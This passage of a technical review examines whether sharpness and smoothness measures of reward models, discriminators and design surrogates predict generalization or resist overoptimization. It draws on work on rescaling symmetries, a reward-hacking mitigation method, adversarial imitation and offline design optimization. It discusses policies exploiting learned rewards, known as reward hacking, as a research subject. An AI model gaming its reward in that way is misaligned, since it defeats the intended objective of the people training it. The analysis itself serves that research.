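A training penalty on the same quantity can still work. Training can first reduce the penalty by balancing the two weights without changing the function, but any further reduction requires changing the function. For a slope of $s$, the shortest possible gradient at $x=1$ is $\sqrt{2s}$, so getting from 3.46 to 1.73 requires reducing the slope from 6 to 1.5. In this network, at least, a strong enough penalty on output sharpness makes the reward less sensitive to its input.

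Ordinary training also tends not to produce the extreme versions. With very small steps, gradient descent on this network keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ constant, so a network that starts with two small weights never reaches weights of 20 and 0.3. So it is safer to compare reward models from one training recipe than models from different developers, whose starting weights, learning rates and weight decay may all differ.

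Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, also argue that a quantity that predicts generalization across many networks is probably worth penalizing, but a useful penalty need not be a good predictor. Their example is weight decay, which penalizes the squared length of the weight vector. Weight decay often improves test performance, although rescaling the weights can change that length without changing the function.

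The defence of penalties is incomplete because the lower limit of 3.46 depends on the architecture. Dinh and colleagues consider weight normalization, which writes a weight vector as a length $s$ times a direction $v/\|v\|$. Multiplying $v$ by 10 leaves the function unchanged but makes it ten times less sensitive to changes in $v$. The normalization layers in transformers have much the same effect on the weights just before them. Training could then lower a penalty that uses perturbations of fixed length by enlarging those weights, without changing any score.

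Weight decay discourages the weight growth that can lower sharpness without changing the function. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly argues for judging sharpness and weight norm together, since a simple rescaling that reduces one often increases the other. The problem may also be small in practice in RLHF, because the policy's learning rate is usually tiny and its weights have little time to grow.

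### Perturbations that scale with the weights

The obvious fix is to make each perturbation proportional to the size of the layer's weights. A 10% change in either weight of the two-weight network moves the score at $x=1$ by 0.6 points, whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 20 and 0.3.

This removes the freedom to rescale whole layers, but a developer can also rescale a single hidden unit by multiplying its incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general formula with a separate $c$ for every unit. Consider a network with two hidden units and all four weights equal to 1. If the first unit's incoming weight becomes 10 and its outgoing weight 0.1, the function stays the same. But the first layer's length rises from about 1.4 to 10, while the second layer's length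 falls only from about 1.4 to 1. In this example, the repaired measure depends on the product of the two lengths, so it rises about fivefold.

Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness in 2021. Its common form scales the perturbation of each weight by that weight's size, so rescaling a single unit doesn't change the measure. *TransGeo* (2022), which locates street photographs by matching them to aerial images, trains with adaptive sharpness because weight scales vary widely within a transformer.

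Transformers have another freedom, however. An attention head compares tokens through the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ of its query and key matrices. As *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) points out, rotating both matrices together leaves every attention score unchanged. More generally, one matrix can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if the other is adjusted to cancel it. The value and output matrices, which also appear only as a product, have the same freedom. (Rotary position encodings, common in recent language models, remove much of it for queries and keys.)

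A rotation changes adaptive sharpness but not ordinary sharpness, which is measured over a ball of perturbations, and a rotated ball is still a ball. Suppose a head has 64 dimensions, and the query and key weights for one input are both $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$. Under adaptive sharpness, the 63 zeros can't be perturbed. After a rotation that makes all 64 coordinates equal to 1/8, each can be perturbed slightly, and the largest change in the attention score is an eighth as large.

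The next table gives the rate at which the output can change per unit of perturbation, before and after each of these harmless operations.

| Perturbation | Whole layer × 10, next ÷ 10 | One unit × 10 in, ÷ 10 out | Queries and keys rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | 3.6 → 20 | 2 → 10 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Proportional to each layer | 8.5 → 8.5 | 2.8 → 14 | 1.4 → 1.4 |
| Proportional to each weight | 8.5 → 8.5 | 2 → 2 | 1.4 → 0.18 |

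Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, try to remove all the transformer symmetries at once. They treat all weight settings connected by these symmetries as a single point, and measure perturbations by distance in the resulting curved space. Exact distances are too hard to compute, so they approximate them. The simplest approximation reproduces existing forms of adaptive sharpness, which suggests that those measures don't account for the space's curvature.

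### Measures built to be invariant

Other repairs change how researchers measure sharpness. In 2020, Yusuke Tsuzuku, Issei Sato and Masashi Sugiyama proposed choosing a separate perturbation scale for each row and column of a weight matrix, so that rescaling a single unit doesn't change the measured sharpness either. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) divides the curvatures by their total and then measures how unevenly they are spread. Curvatures of 4, 1 and 1 therefore give the same result as 400, 100 and 100. This measure is invariant only when researchers compute it one layer at a time.

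Relative flatness, a measure Petzka and colleagues published in 2021, multiplies curvature by the size of the weights. Higher values mean a sharper minimum, despite the name. For a reward model's final layer, which has a single output, the measure is the squared length of the weight vector times the total curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. Multiplying the weights by $c$ and dividing their inputs by $c$ multiplies the first factor by $c^2$ and divides the second by $c^2$, so relative flatness stays the same.

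Relative flatness is invariant to rescalings that preserve the function, but it can still change when the reward model's preferences don't. Suppose the model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 1 point. Multiplying all its scores by 10 leaves every ranking the same. But the Bradley-Terry loss is nearly flat for very confident predictions, so this pair's contribution to relative flatness falls by a factor of about 43, which makes the model look much flatter.

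Adaptive output sharpness has the opposite problem. In the two-weight network, it is always $\sqrt2$ times the score, so multiplying the scores by 10 makes it ten times larger. The repairs correct for the arbitrary scale of the weights but not for the arbitrary scale of the scores.

The theory behind relative flatness also assumes that labels are locally constant, so a slightly altered example deserves the same label. This resembles the assumption that the true reward is smooth, and both are doubtful for text because adding "not" to the sentence about mushrooms should reverse an annotator's choice.

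### How easily a reward model's judgment flips

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply weight perturbations to individual responses. They use GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, so a response's advantage $A_j$ is its score minus its group's average. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. The researchers ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign.

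Answering this for all the weights requires a separate gradient for every response, and they ran out of memory even with fairly small reward models. They therefore perturb only the final layer, or head. The rest of the network turns a response into a vector of features $h_j$, and the head computes the score as $w \cdot h_j + b$. The radius follows in three steps:

1. The constant $b$ cancels when the group's average is subtracted, so $A_j = w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average feature vector of the group.
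2. Changing the head by $\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. For a change of length $\epsilon$, this is at most $\epsilon\,\|h_j - \bar h\|$.
3. The sign can flip once this reaches $|A_j|$, so the smallest change that can flip it has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}$$

Suppose the head is $w = (3, 4)$. Response P differs from the group average by $(1, 0)$, so its advantage and radius are both 3. Response Q differs by $(0, 1)$, so both are 4. Response R differs by $(2, -1)$. Its advantage is $6 - 4 = 2$, but its radius is only 0.89 because most of its difference from the group average is in a direction that has no effect on the reward.

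Ono and colleagues do not examine how rescaling affects this radius. Multiplying the head by $c$ and dividing all the features by $c$ leaves every score the same but shrinks $\|h_j-\bar h\|$ by a factor of $c$, so every radius grows by a factor of $c$. With $c = 10$, the three radii become 30, 40 and 8.9. A developer who compared two reward models by their average radius could therefore find either one larger, depending on how each model was scaled.

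Dividing by the length of the head removes the problem:

$$\frac{\Delta_j}{\|w\|} = \frac{|w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)|}{\|w\|\,\|h_j-\bar h\|} = |\cos\theta_j|$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the angle between the head and the response's deviation from the group. The cosines are 0.6 for P, 0.8 for Q and 0.18 for R, and they stay the same if $c$ changes or if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. A cosine near 1 means that the response deviates from the group almost entirely in the direction that the head rewards.

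The algorithm doesn't need this correction, because it only uses radii relative to one another. It multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is a chosen quantile of the radii in the current batch. Suppose the radii are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and the chosen quantile is 2. The multipliers are then −1, 0, 0.5 and 0.75. If rescaling makes every radius ten times larger, $\epsilon$ becomes 20 and the multipliers stay the same. If $\epsilon$ were fixed at 2, the multipliers would range from 0.8 to about 0.98 after rescaling, and the method would change the advantages very little.

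If the developer chooses the 0.4 quantile, about 40% of the responses in every batch get a negative multiplier, whether the reward model is excellent or useless. The radius can pick out a reward model's less reliable judgments, but because the cutoff is a quantile, the method gives no reason to trust or distrust the model overall.

Even the cosine depends on an arbitrary choice, the scale of each feature. Many transformers multiply each feature by a trainable number just before the head, so a developer can rescale one feature and adjust its head weight to compensate. Suppose the second feature becomes ten times larger and its head weight ten times smaller, so that $w = (3, 0.4)$. The scores stay the same and P still has a radius of 3, but Q's radius falls from 4 to 0.4, so Q changes from the safer judgment to the riskier one. The batch quantile no longer helps, because the order has changed.

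Ono and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version that would mostly solve this. It measures the length of a change to the head by how strongly the training comparisons rule it out, so a change that would contradict many annotators counts as long. If a feature is stretched, this measure stretches to match, apart from a term that represents the prior. But this version needs the reward model's training data, which developers who use someone else's model often lack.

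Perturbing only the head can also be misleading. The paper proves that the head's radius is never smaller than the corresponding first-order estimate for all the weights, but it can be far larger. For example, the two-weight network could have weights of 0.2 and 30, with the second as the head. For a group with one response at $x=1$ and one at $x=0$, the head's radius is then 30, but changing the first weight by 0.2 is enough to erase the advantage.

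To check whether this matters in practice, the researchers had a policy write eight responses to each of 500 prompts, then added random noise to all the weights of a reward model with about a billion parameters. The noise in each weight matrix was about a tenth as large as the matrix, so rescaling whole layers would not have affected the test. Responses with a larger radius kept the sign of their advantage more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Some of this correlation was inevitable, since an advantage close to zero changes sign easily under almost any noise. But the result suggests that the head is a reasonable stand-in for the whole network in an ordinary reward model.

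### Do the repaired measures predict generalization?

A measure can be invariant without predicting anything. Most of the evidence on prediction comes from supervised learning, where researchers ask whether flatter networks have a smaller gap between training and test performance.

Yiding Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2019, comparing more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. Sharpness did better than most of the other measures. But according to Cheng and colleagues, two measures that combined sharpness with the size of the weights had rank correlations of only 0.36 and 0.40 with the generalization gap. A correlation of 0.36 means ordering about 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Leaving out the size of the weights made little difference.

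*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko et al., 2023) tested adaptive sharpness on more modern networks. These included image classifiers trained from scratch and pretrained models fine-tuned for images and text, mostly transformers. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which helped generalization in some setups and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper models consistently made fewer errors on data unlike their training data.

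Da Silva and colleagues attribute results like these to the symmetries of attention. Their measure correlates strongly with generalization for transformers on image and text classification, but only when it includes the higher-order terms that adaptive sharpness omits. To use such a correlation, a developer would also need to know in advance whether sharper or flatter models do better on the task.

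Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, designed a more controlled comparison. They trained image classifiers with and without common ways of improving generalization, including weight decay, SAM and data augmentation (random rotations and crops of the training images). Each method ran from the same ten sets of starting weights, with the data in the same order. The researchers then computed relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines weights with gradients so that rescaling whole layers has no effect. Higher values mean sharper for both. For one network, ResNet-18, on the CIFAR-10 images, the averages were:

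| Training method | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.0% | 58.6% | 0.03 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 0.07 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 0.11 | 75 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 3.9 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 5.6 | 4,971 |

The flattest network performed worst and the sharpest performed best. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is designed to find flat minima, found sharper ones than plain training by both measures.

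The augmentation results call for some caution because those networks reached only about 98% or 99% training accuracy, instead of 100%. A classifier's training loss is nearly flat when its predictions are correct and extremely confident, so a less confident network looks sharper for that reason alone. The comparison between plain training and SAM is more convincing because both reached about 100% training accuracy.

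Sharper isn't reliably better either. Increasing SAM's perturbation length from 0.05 to 0.25 raised test accuracy from 79.4% to 83.5% and made the network much sharper. At 0.5, the Fisher–Rao norm rose further but accuracy fell to 62.9%. On a harder set of images, the SAM network was both flatter and more accurate than the plain one.

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects how complicated a function the network has learned. In one experiment, small networks separated two circles of points. Moving the circles closer together made the networks sharper, even though all of them classified every test point correctly. Training on random labels also made networks sharper, and those networks had learned nothing useful. A developer who saw only the relative flatness scores would wrongly choose a ResNet-18 that had memorized entirely random labels, which scored 47, over the best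 network in the table, which scored about a hundred times as much.

Cheng and colleagues report more encouraging results from combining two measurements, adaptive sharpness and the function norm. The function norm is the overall size of a network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, after removing shifts that do not affect its predictions. They compare pairs of networks in which one is lower on both measurements, and count how often that network has the larger generalization gap. Random guessing would be wrong half the time.

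The size of the perturbation mattered a lot. For ResNet-18 without normalization layers, sharpness under tiny perturbations, combined with the length of the weight vector, was wrong for 49.5% of such pairs. Using random perturbations about half as large as the weights reduced this to 3.4%, and combining these larger perturbations with the function norm reduced it to 1.5%. This is a concern for methods that estimate output sharpness or policy flatness from a gradient norm, because a gradient only describes the effect of tiny perturbations.

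The combination was wrong about 31% of the time for another image classifier, a WideResNet without normalization layers. The function norm would also be hard to apply to reward models, because it would measure the spread of the scores, which can keep growing with longer training even when the rankings stay the same.

Held-out comparisons directly measure accuracy on familiar data, so developers have little need for sharpness to predict it. Sharpness would be more useful if it predicted errors on the unfamiliar responses that optimization produces. Classifiers are only a rough guide to whether it does, but sharper classifiers often did better on unfamiliar data in the 2023 study and did better on corrupted images in the table above.

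## Does enforcing smoothness help in robot imitation and design optimization?

Enforcing smoothness often improves results in robot imitation and design optimization, but ordinary regularizers often help about as much. A better result also doesn't show that the learned objective became more accurate. These fields are useful test cases because researchers constrain the learned function, optimize against it, and then judge the outcome by a score that the optimizer never received. In robot imitation, that score is the simulator's own reward, while in design optimization it comes from a simulator or a stronger model fitted to more data.

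### A gradient penalty for simulated robots

Blondé and colleagues studied six simulated robots, from a double pendulum with one control to a humanoid with 17. For each robot, they trained an expert on the simulator's reward and usually recorded ten of its runs. They kept every twentieth step, which left about 500 examples of what the expert did. The imitator learned only from a discriminator trained on these examples.

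Their main algorithm is off-policy, meaning it stores experience in a buffer and keeps training on it even after the policy has changed. On-policy training uses only experience from the current policy and can need up to 100 times as much simulated experience.

Without a gradient penalty on the discriminator, the off-policy imitator earned almost no reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly, and adding label smoothing helped considerably more, but the imitator still fell far short of the expert. With the gradient penalty, it came close to the expert, and label smoothing then made little difference. The pendulum was the only robot for which the penalty didn't matter much. The one-sided penalty worked about as well as the two-sided one, so keeping the slope below the limit seems to be enough.

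In on-policy training, the imitator reached peak performance even without the penalty. The penalty sped up learning on three of the five robots tested, most clearly on the humanoid, and slowed it on the other two.

### Why a spiky reward is hard to learn from

The researchers attribute this difference to how the policy learns about future rewards. An action's immediate reward is a poor guide to where the action leads, so the algorithm trains a second network to predict the action's value, which is the sum of the current and later rewards, with each further step discounted by a factor $\gamma$. The on-policy algorithm estimates values from the rewards of whole runs, in which hundreds of ordinary rewards dilute one spurious spike.

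The off-policy algorithm uses bootstrapping, which means its training target for an action is the next few rewards plus the value network's own prediction for the state that follows. Blondé and colleagues argue that a spike in the reward then produces a spike in the predicted values, and the policy shifts toward the actions with those high values. The spike also makes the value network harder to train, because its targets vary sharply.

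They support this with a bound on how steep the value can be. Suppose the reward has Lipschitz constant $\delta$, and one time step can multiply a small difference in state and action by at most $c$. Changing the starting point slightly then changes the current reward at a rate of at most $\delta$, the next reward at a rate of at most $\delta c$, and so on. The slope of the value is therefore at most

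$$\delta\,\big(1 + \gamma c + (\gamma c)^2 + \dots\big)$$

With $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to about 9 if $c = 0.9$, however long the run lasts. If $c = 1.1$, it reaches about 57,000 after 100 steps. Blondé and colleagues call this compounding variations. A smooth reward guarantees a smooth value only if the robot and its policy don't amplify small differences, and a robot losing its balance surely amplifies them.

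The different formula in their paper is wrong. For an endless run, it limits the slope to $\delta/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2 C}$, where $C$ plays roughly the role of $c^2$. The proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of gradients is never more than the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the gradients point the same way. Suppose the state never changes and the reward rises by 1 per unit of state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value rises by 100 per unit, but the published limit is about 7. The corrected bound above still supports their qualitative conclusion.

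The argument also applies to any reward function with the same Lipschitz constant, including one that rewards the robot for falling over. It concerns whether the value network can learn the reward's consequences, which has little to do with whether the reward is right.

The on-policy experiment also doesn't isolate bootstrapping, because the off-policy algorithm differs in other ways too. Its discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of old policies, and its policy directly follows the slope of the value network. Either of these differences could also make the gradient penalty more important. A further complication is that all the main off-policy runs already used a technique that smooths the value network with respect to the robot's actions, and it wasn't enough without the gradient penalty.

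### Does satisfying the constraint predict success?

Blondé and colleagues also measured how well the discriminator obeyed its limit at the states and actions the trained policy actually produced. With a limit of 1, their index is

$$\exp\!\big(-\max(0,\ \|\nabla D\| - 1)^2\big)$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the expert produced the action. The index is 1 if the slope is within the limit, 0.37 if the slope is 2 and about 0.02 if it is 3.

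They first varied where the penalty applied. Penalizing the slope on lines between the imitator's examples and the expert's gave an index close to 1 and the best returns on all but the easiest robot. Penalizing it at noisy copies of either set of examples gave intermediate returns and an index between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on the robot. With no penalty, the index and returns were both near zero. They then varied the penalty's strength from 0.001 to 10, and the index and returns again rose together. They conclude that satisfying the constraint predicts return well.

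This result comes closer than any other in these two fields to testing smoothness as a measure, but it is weaker than it sounds. The paper bases the relationship on a reading of training curves and doesn't report a correlation coefficient. More importantly, the index varied because the penalty was varied, so if the penalty helped for some other reason, such as slowing the discriminator down, the index would still rise with the returns. A better test would be to train many imitators with identical settings and see whether those with smoother discriminators did better.

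Another of their experiments suggests that the relationship no longer holds when the discriminator is very smooth. They set the target slope to 0 instead of 1, which pushes the discriminator to be flat. At the usual strength, the imitator performed poorly. A nearly flat discriminator would presumably have scored close to 1 on the index above, so a developer who relied on the index would have given one of the worst discriminators a top rating.

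The index also measures the slope of $D$, but the policy receives the reward $-\ln(1-D)$, whose slope is the slope of $D$ divided by $1-D$. If $D$ has a slope of 1, the reward has a slope of 2 where $D = 0.5$ and 100 where $D = 0.99$. The reward can therefore be steepest where the discriminator most strongly misclassifies the imitator's behavior as the expert's. Blondé and colleagues reply that this seldom matters in practice, because the discriminator keeps learning and the imitator's scores ideally settle around 0.5. A reward model that developers train once and then freeze lacks this safeguard.

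Their paper then proposes multiplying the rewards by a factor between 0 and 1, which it describes as "provably more robust". But it defines robustness as a low Lipschitz constant, and scaling down the rewards always lowers that constant, as discussed earlier. The factor may vary over time, which can change the best policy, but the proof of robustness doesn't depend on that.

### A comparison of half a million agents

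Blondé and colleagues call the constraint on the reward necessary, at least with their modest computing power. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* challenges this with a much larger study that trained over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. Five tasks used walking or running robots similar to those in the earlier study. The others used a simulated hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail or turn a pen, and two of these had demonstrations from people rather than from trained agents.

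The researchers randomly chose each agent's settings, including its learning rates, network sizes and discriminator regularizer. They then compared the 95th percentile of performance under each regularizer, which is roughly what a developer could expect from trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. A regularizer therefore couldn't win just because the other settings happened to suit it.

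Spectral normalization did best overall. The gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were about equal and only slightly behind. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay are standard ways to prevent overfitting in ordinary prediction tasks, but the researchers had not seen anyone use either in adversarial imitation.

They also achieved excellent results without an explicit regularizer on four robots for which Blondé and colleagues had found the gradient penalty necessary. They left out the pendulum, which they considered too simple. Regularization did matter on the humanoid and hand tasks.

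The discriminator's learning rate explains part of the disagreement. Without a regularizer inside the network, the best rate was one millionth, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for training the policy. With spectral normalization, the gradient penalty, dropout or weight decay, the rate mattered much less. A developer who tests the penalty at a single ordinary learning rate could easily conclude that the penalty is necessary.

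Other rankings also changed between the studies. Spectral normalization alone performed poorly in the first study but best in the second. Another method, which treats the imitator's behaviour as unlabelled rather than wrong, failed on every robot in the first study but was the best choice for human demonstrations in the second. Because the results depend so much on settings, the larger study deserves more weight on whether the penalty is necessary.

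In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues respond that dropout and weight decay also make the discriminator smoother. For example, switching off a fraction $p$ of the units multiplies a layer's Lipschitz constant by $1-p$. On this view, the larger study supports their position, since the best methods all limit the discriminator's slope directly or indirectly.

This is possible, but the factor of $1-p$ compares the same weights with and without dropout, and training can enlarge the weights to compensate. The reply also makes the original claim much harder to test. Nearly every regularizer keeps a network's output from changing abruptly, so if all of them count as enforcing smoothness, we can't tell from their success whether smoothness helped or some other effect of regularization did. Measuring the discriminator's slope under each method would help, because the reply would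 be wrong if dropout gave good returns with a steep discriminator.

### Easier learning or a more accurate reward?

Smoothness seems to help imitation mostly by making learning easier. Suppose the expert holds a robot's hand at 10 cm and the imitator holds it at 0 cm. A discriminator that separates them perfectly could give a probability near 1 at 10 cm and near 0 everywhere else, so moving the hand from 0 to 5 cm would barely increase the reward. A smoother discriminator might give 0.1 at 0 cm, 0.3 at 5 cm and 0.5 at 10 cm, which correspond to rewards of 0.11, 0.36 and 0.69. It classifies less accurately, but the imitator can learn which way to move because the reward rises steadily as the hand approaches 10 cm.

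Blondé and colleagues say something similar themselves. They note that a peaked reward is hard to optimize even if every peak is in the right place. They also suggest that penalizing the slope on lines between the imitator and the expert works best because it creates a path of gradually rising rewards. (The noise in the alternatives was so large that those penalties covered much of the input space, so this wasn't a clean comparison between smoothing the path and smoothing the peaks.)

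The way the imitator failed supports the same conclusion. Overoptimized policies usually gain true reward before losing it, but the off-policy imitator barely earned any without the penalty.

The best evidence that enforcing smoothness makes a learned reward more accurate comes from experiments with human demonstrations. The larger study found that regularizing the discriminator helped more with human data than with recordings of trained agents. It suggests that the discriminator overfits more easily to human quirks, such as pausing to think before moving. A discriminator that rewarded those pauses would be wrong about the task, not just hard to learn from. But smaller discriminators and lower learning rates also helped more with human data, and spectral normalization was not the best regularizer there. Only two of the study's tasks used human data.

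Blondé and colleagues also tried a reward that they trained before the policy and then froze, as developers usually do with reward models. It gave high scores to behaviour that resembled the expert's data. They didn't combine it with the gradient penalty, so the experiment can't show whether smoothness protects a frozen reward. On every robot, the imitator stopped improving well below the expert's level. It had learned to stay upright until time ran out, but the reward was too flat near good behaviour to guide further improvement, since nearly everything the imitator did by then earned the same amount.

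### Smoothing a surrogate before and during a search

Design optimization is closer to the situation of a frozen reward model, because the engineer can't correct the surrogate with new measurements. Yu and colleagues try to make it safer to search with RoMA, short for robust model adaptation, which has two steps:

1. Before the search, train the surrogate to predict well even when random noise alters the designs and the worst small perturbation alters its weights. The perturbation of each layer is proportional to the layer's size, so rescaling whole layers has no effect on it.
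2. During the search, adjust the surrogate before each change to the design. The adjustment lowers the input gradient norm at the current design while keeping the prediction there close to its previous value. The weights must stay within the same small distance of the original surrogate.

The first step targets sensitivity to both inputs and weights, and the second targets the slope where the search will use it next. This addresses a weakness of gradient penalties on training data, which may have little effect once the search moves away from that data.

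Yu and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from Design-Bench, a public collection of design problems. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the table gives the true score of each method's best design, averaged over 16 runs.

| Task | RoMA | Best other method | Plain gradient ascent | RoMA's rank among seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 3.357 | 3.408 | 2.894 | 4 |
| Molecule | 6.890 | 6.876 | 6.636 | 1 |
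| Superconductor | 103.9 | 127.0 | 89.6 | 3 |
| Hopper controller | 2,467 | 2,396 | 1,051 | 1 |
| Ant body shape | 468.5 | 399.9 | 399.9 | 1 |
| D'Kitty body shape | 384.3 | 431.6 | 390.7 | 4 |

To average across tasks, the researchers rescaled each score so that the worst design in the dataset counts as 0 and the best as 1. RoMA averaged 1.705, barely ahead of the runner-up, NEMO, at 1.687. RoMA's lead was clear only on the ant task. On the molecule and Hopper tasks, its lead was much smaller than the variation between runs. The paper says RoMA is best on four tasks, but it counts scores within one standard deviation of the best as ties.

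RoMA's lead over plain gradient ascent, which averaged 1.237, is more impressive, as is its lead in median designs. Its median designs averaged 1.103, against 0.960 for the next-best method, so its typical proposals improved more than its best ones. But RoMA did no better than plain gradient ascent on either measure for D'Kitty, a four-legged robot, and its median designs were worse on the molecule task.

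The researchers tested which parts of RoMA mattered by removing some of them, but only on the Hopper task, where the goal is to choose the weights of a controller for a hopping robot. Training with perturbed weights greatly improved the score, and adjusting the surrogate during the search improved it further. Adjusting it using only the gradient norm gave a score of 2,183, and using only the consistency of predictions gave 2,082, compared with 2,467 for both. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but with 16 runs each they probably aren't due to chance. So smoothing at the current design helps, but mostly in combination with a term unrelated to slope. Even the simplest version trained with noisy inputs, so the experiment can't show how much that noise contributed.

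RoMA also shortens its search steps as the predicted score rises, and the search stops once the prediction exceeds the starting design's score by a set number of standard deviations. This limits the predicted improvement regardless of how smooth the surrogate is. These experiments keep that limit in place, so it might account for some of RoMA's advantage over plain gradient ascent.

The researchers also tried weaker weight perturbations and a different balance between the two terms of the adjustment. The best scores changed by less than 3% on four tasks, by 7% on D'Kitty and by 15% on Hopper. They see this as a sign that the method is easy to tune, which is fair. But if smoothness were responsible for the gains, a fivefold change in smoothing should probably have had more effect.

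### Penalizing output sharpness

Dao and colleagues propose IGNITE, an algorithm that can add a penalty to almost any method of offline design optimization. The penalty limits the surrogate's output sharpness, which is how much its average prediction changes when its weights change slightly. During training, the penalty grows while the sharpness is above a threshold and shrinks while it is below. An earlier 2024 regularizer from the same group also reduces the surrogate's sensitivity to changes in its weights.

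They added IGNITE to 11 existing methods on four Design-Bench tasks, including the ant and D'Kitty tasks. In the other two, TF Bind 8 and TF Bind 10, the goal is to find DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein. The best design improved in 35 of the 44 cases, stayed the same in five and got worse in four.

The largest gain, reported as 9.6%, is a rise of 0.096 in the normalized score. The cases that improved did so by 0.019 on average, and many of the gains are smaller than one standard deviation between runs. But 35 cases improved and four declined, which would be surprising if the penalty had no effect, even given that the cases share tasks and data.

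The four declines were all under 0.01. Two occurred with COMs, which already trains the surrogate to give low scores to designs the search is likely to exploit. Three of the five cases with no change involved Bayesian optimization, which chooses designs partly by how uncertain the model is about them. The penalty may help less when a method already guards against overestimation, though RoMA, another such method, improved in three of its four cases.

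For two of the methods, Dao and colleagues compared IGNITE with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which is meant to reduce the sharpness of the loss, and with L1 and L2 penalties, which discourage large weights. REINFORCE trains a policy to propose designs that the surrogate scores highly, much as RLHF trains a language model. The gains below are in hundredths of the normalized score.

| Method and task | IGNITE | SAM | L1 | L2 |
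|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, ant | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| REINFORCE, D'Kitty | 9.6 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| REINFORCE, TF Bind 8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| REINFORCE, TF Bind 10 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient ascent, ant | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent, D'Kitty | 0.5 | −1.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Gradient ascent, TF Bind 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gradient ascent, TF Bind 10 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

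IGNITE did best in seven of the eight rows, so output sharpness looks like a better target than loss sharpness for this purpose. But as in imitation, an ordinary regularizer provided much of the benefit, with an L1 penalty alone achieving more than half of the largest gain.

Dao and colleagues had to tune the threshold, trying seven values on two of the methods and two of the tasks. A threshold that was too strict or too loose could make the designs worse than using no penalty. They chose the value that gave the best true scores, which an engineer can't do without new measurements. (Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the largest weight perturbation that still allowed stable training.) A surrogate can therefore be too smooth, and an engineer can't detect this from its sharpness alone.

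Dao and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, low sharpness on the training designs implies low sharpness on unseen ones. The theorem bounds the surrogate's sharpness, not its error, and it covers only unseen designs from the same source as the training data. An aggressive search soon moves beyond such designs. The theorem also assumes that the average prediction curves upwards in every direction of weight space. Standard networks with a linear output layer can't satisfy this assumption, because their predictions are linear in the last layer's weights, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The paper constructs a special surrogate that does satisfy it.

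### Later results and unreliable judges

Dao and colleagues later tested RoMA too, as one of their 11 methods. Without IGNITE, it scored 0.569 on the ant task, compared with 0.303 for plain gradient ascent. But plain gradient ascent found better designs on TF Bind 8, where it scored 0.980 to RoMA's 0.665, and on TF Bind 10, where it scored 0.651 to RoMA's 0.550, so RoMA's smoothing clearly did not protect the search on every task.

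They left the Hopper, superconductor and molecule tasks out of their main comparison because earlier work had found the tasks' scoring functions noisy or inaccurate. These tasks make up half of RoMA's original evaluation, and Hopper is the only task on which Yu and colleagues tested RoMA's components separately. In a supplementary test on the superconductor and molecule tasks, IGNITE still improved results by up to 0.021.

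Fitted models also score the protein, molecule and superconductor tasks, because nobody can synthesize and measure every proposed design. These scores are gold rewards in the sense used earlier, a limitation Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A surrogate could score well by making the same errors as the model that scores it. The ant and D'Kitty scores come from physics simulators, so RoMA's clear win on the ant and lack of gain on D'Kitty are probably its most reliable results.

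### Does sharpness track overestimation?

None of these papers' main results correlate a smoothness score with overestimation across models. Yu and colleagues present RoMA as a response to the danger that a surrogate will overrate the designs it leads to, but they report the true scores of those designs rather than the gap between predicted and true scores. One can improve without the other, since a method might find better designs while overestimating them just as much, or reduce overestimation by barely moving from the original data.

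Dao and colleagues come somewhat closer, because they measured the surrogate's sharpness at the designs the search produced. On TF Bind 10, IGNITE reduced sharpness from 0.24 to 0.14 for REINFORCE and from 1.07 to 0.63 for gradient ascent. Sharpness fell by about 40% in both cases, but the best design improved by 0.035 with REINFORCE and by only 0.002 with gradient ascent.

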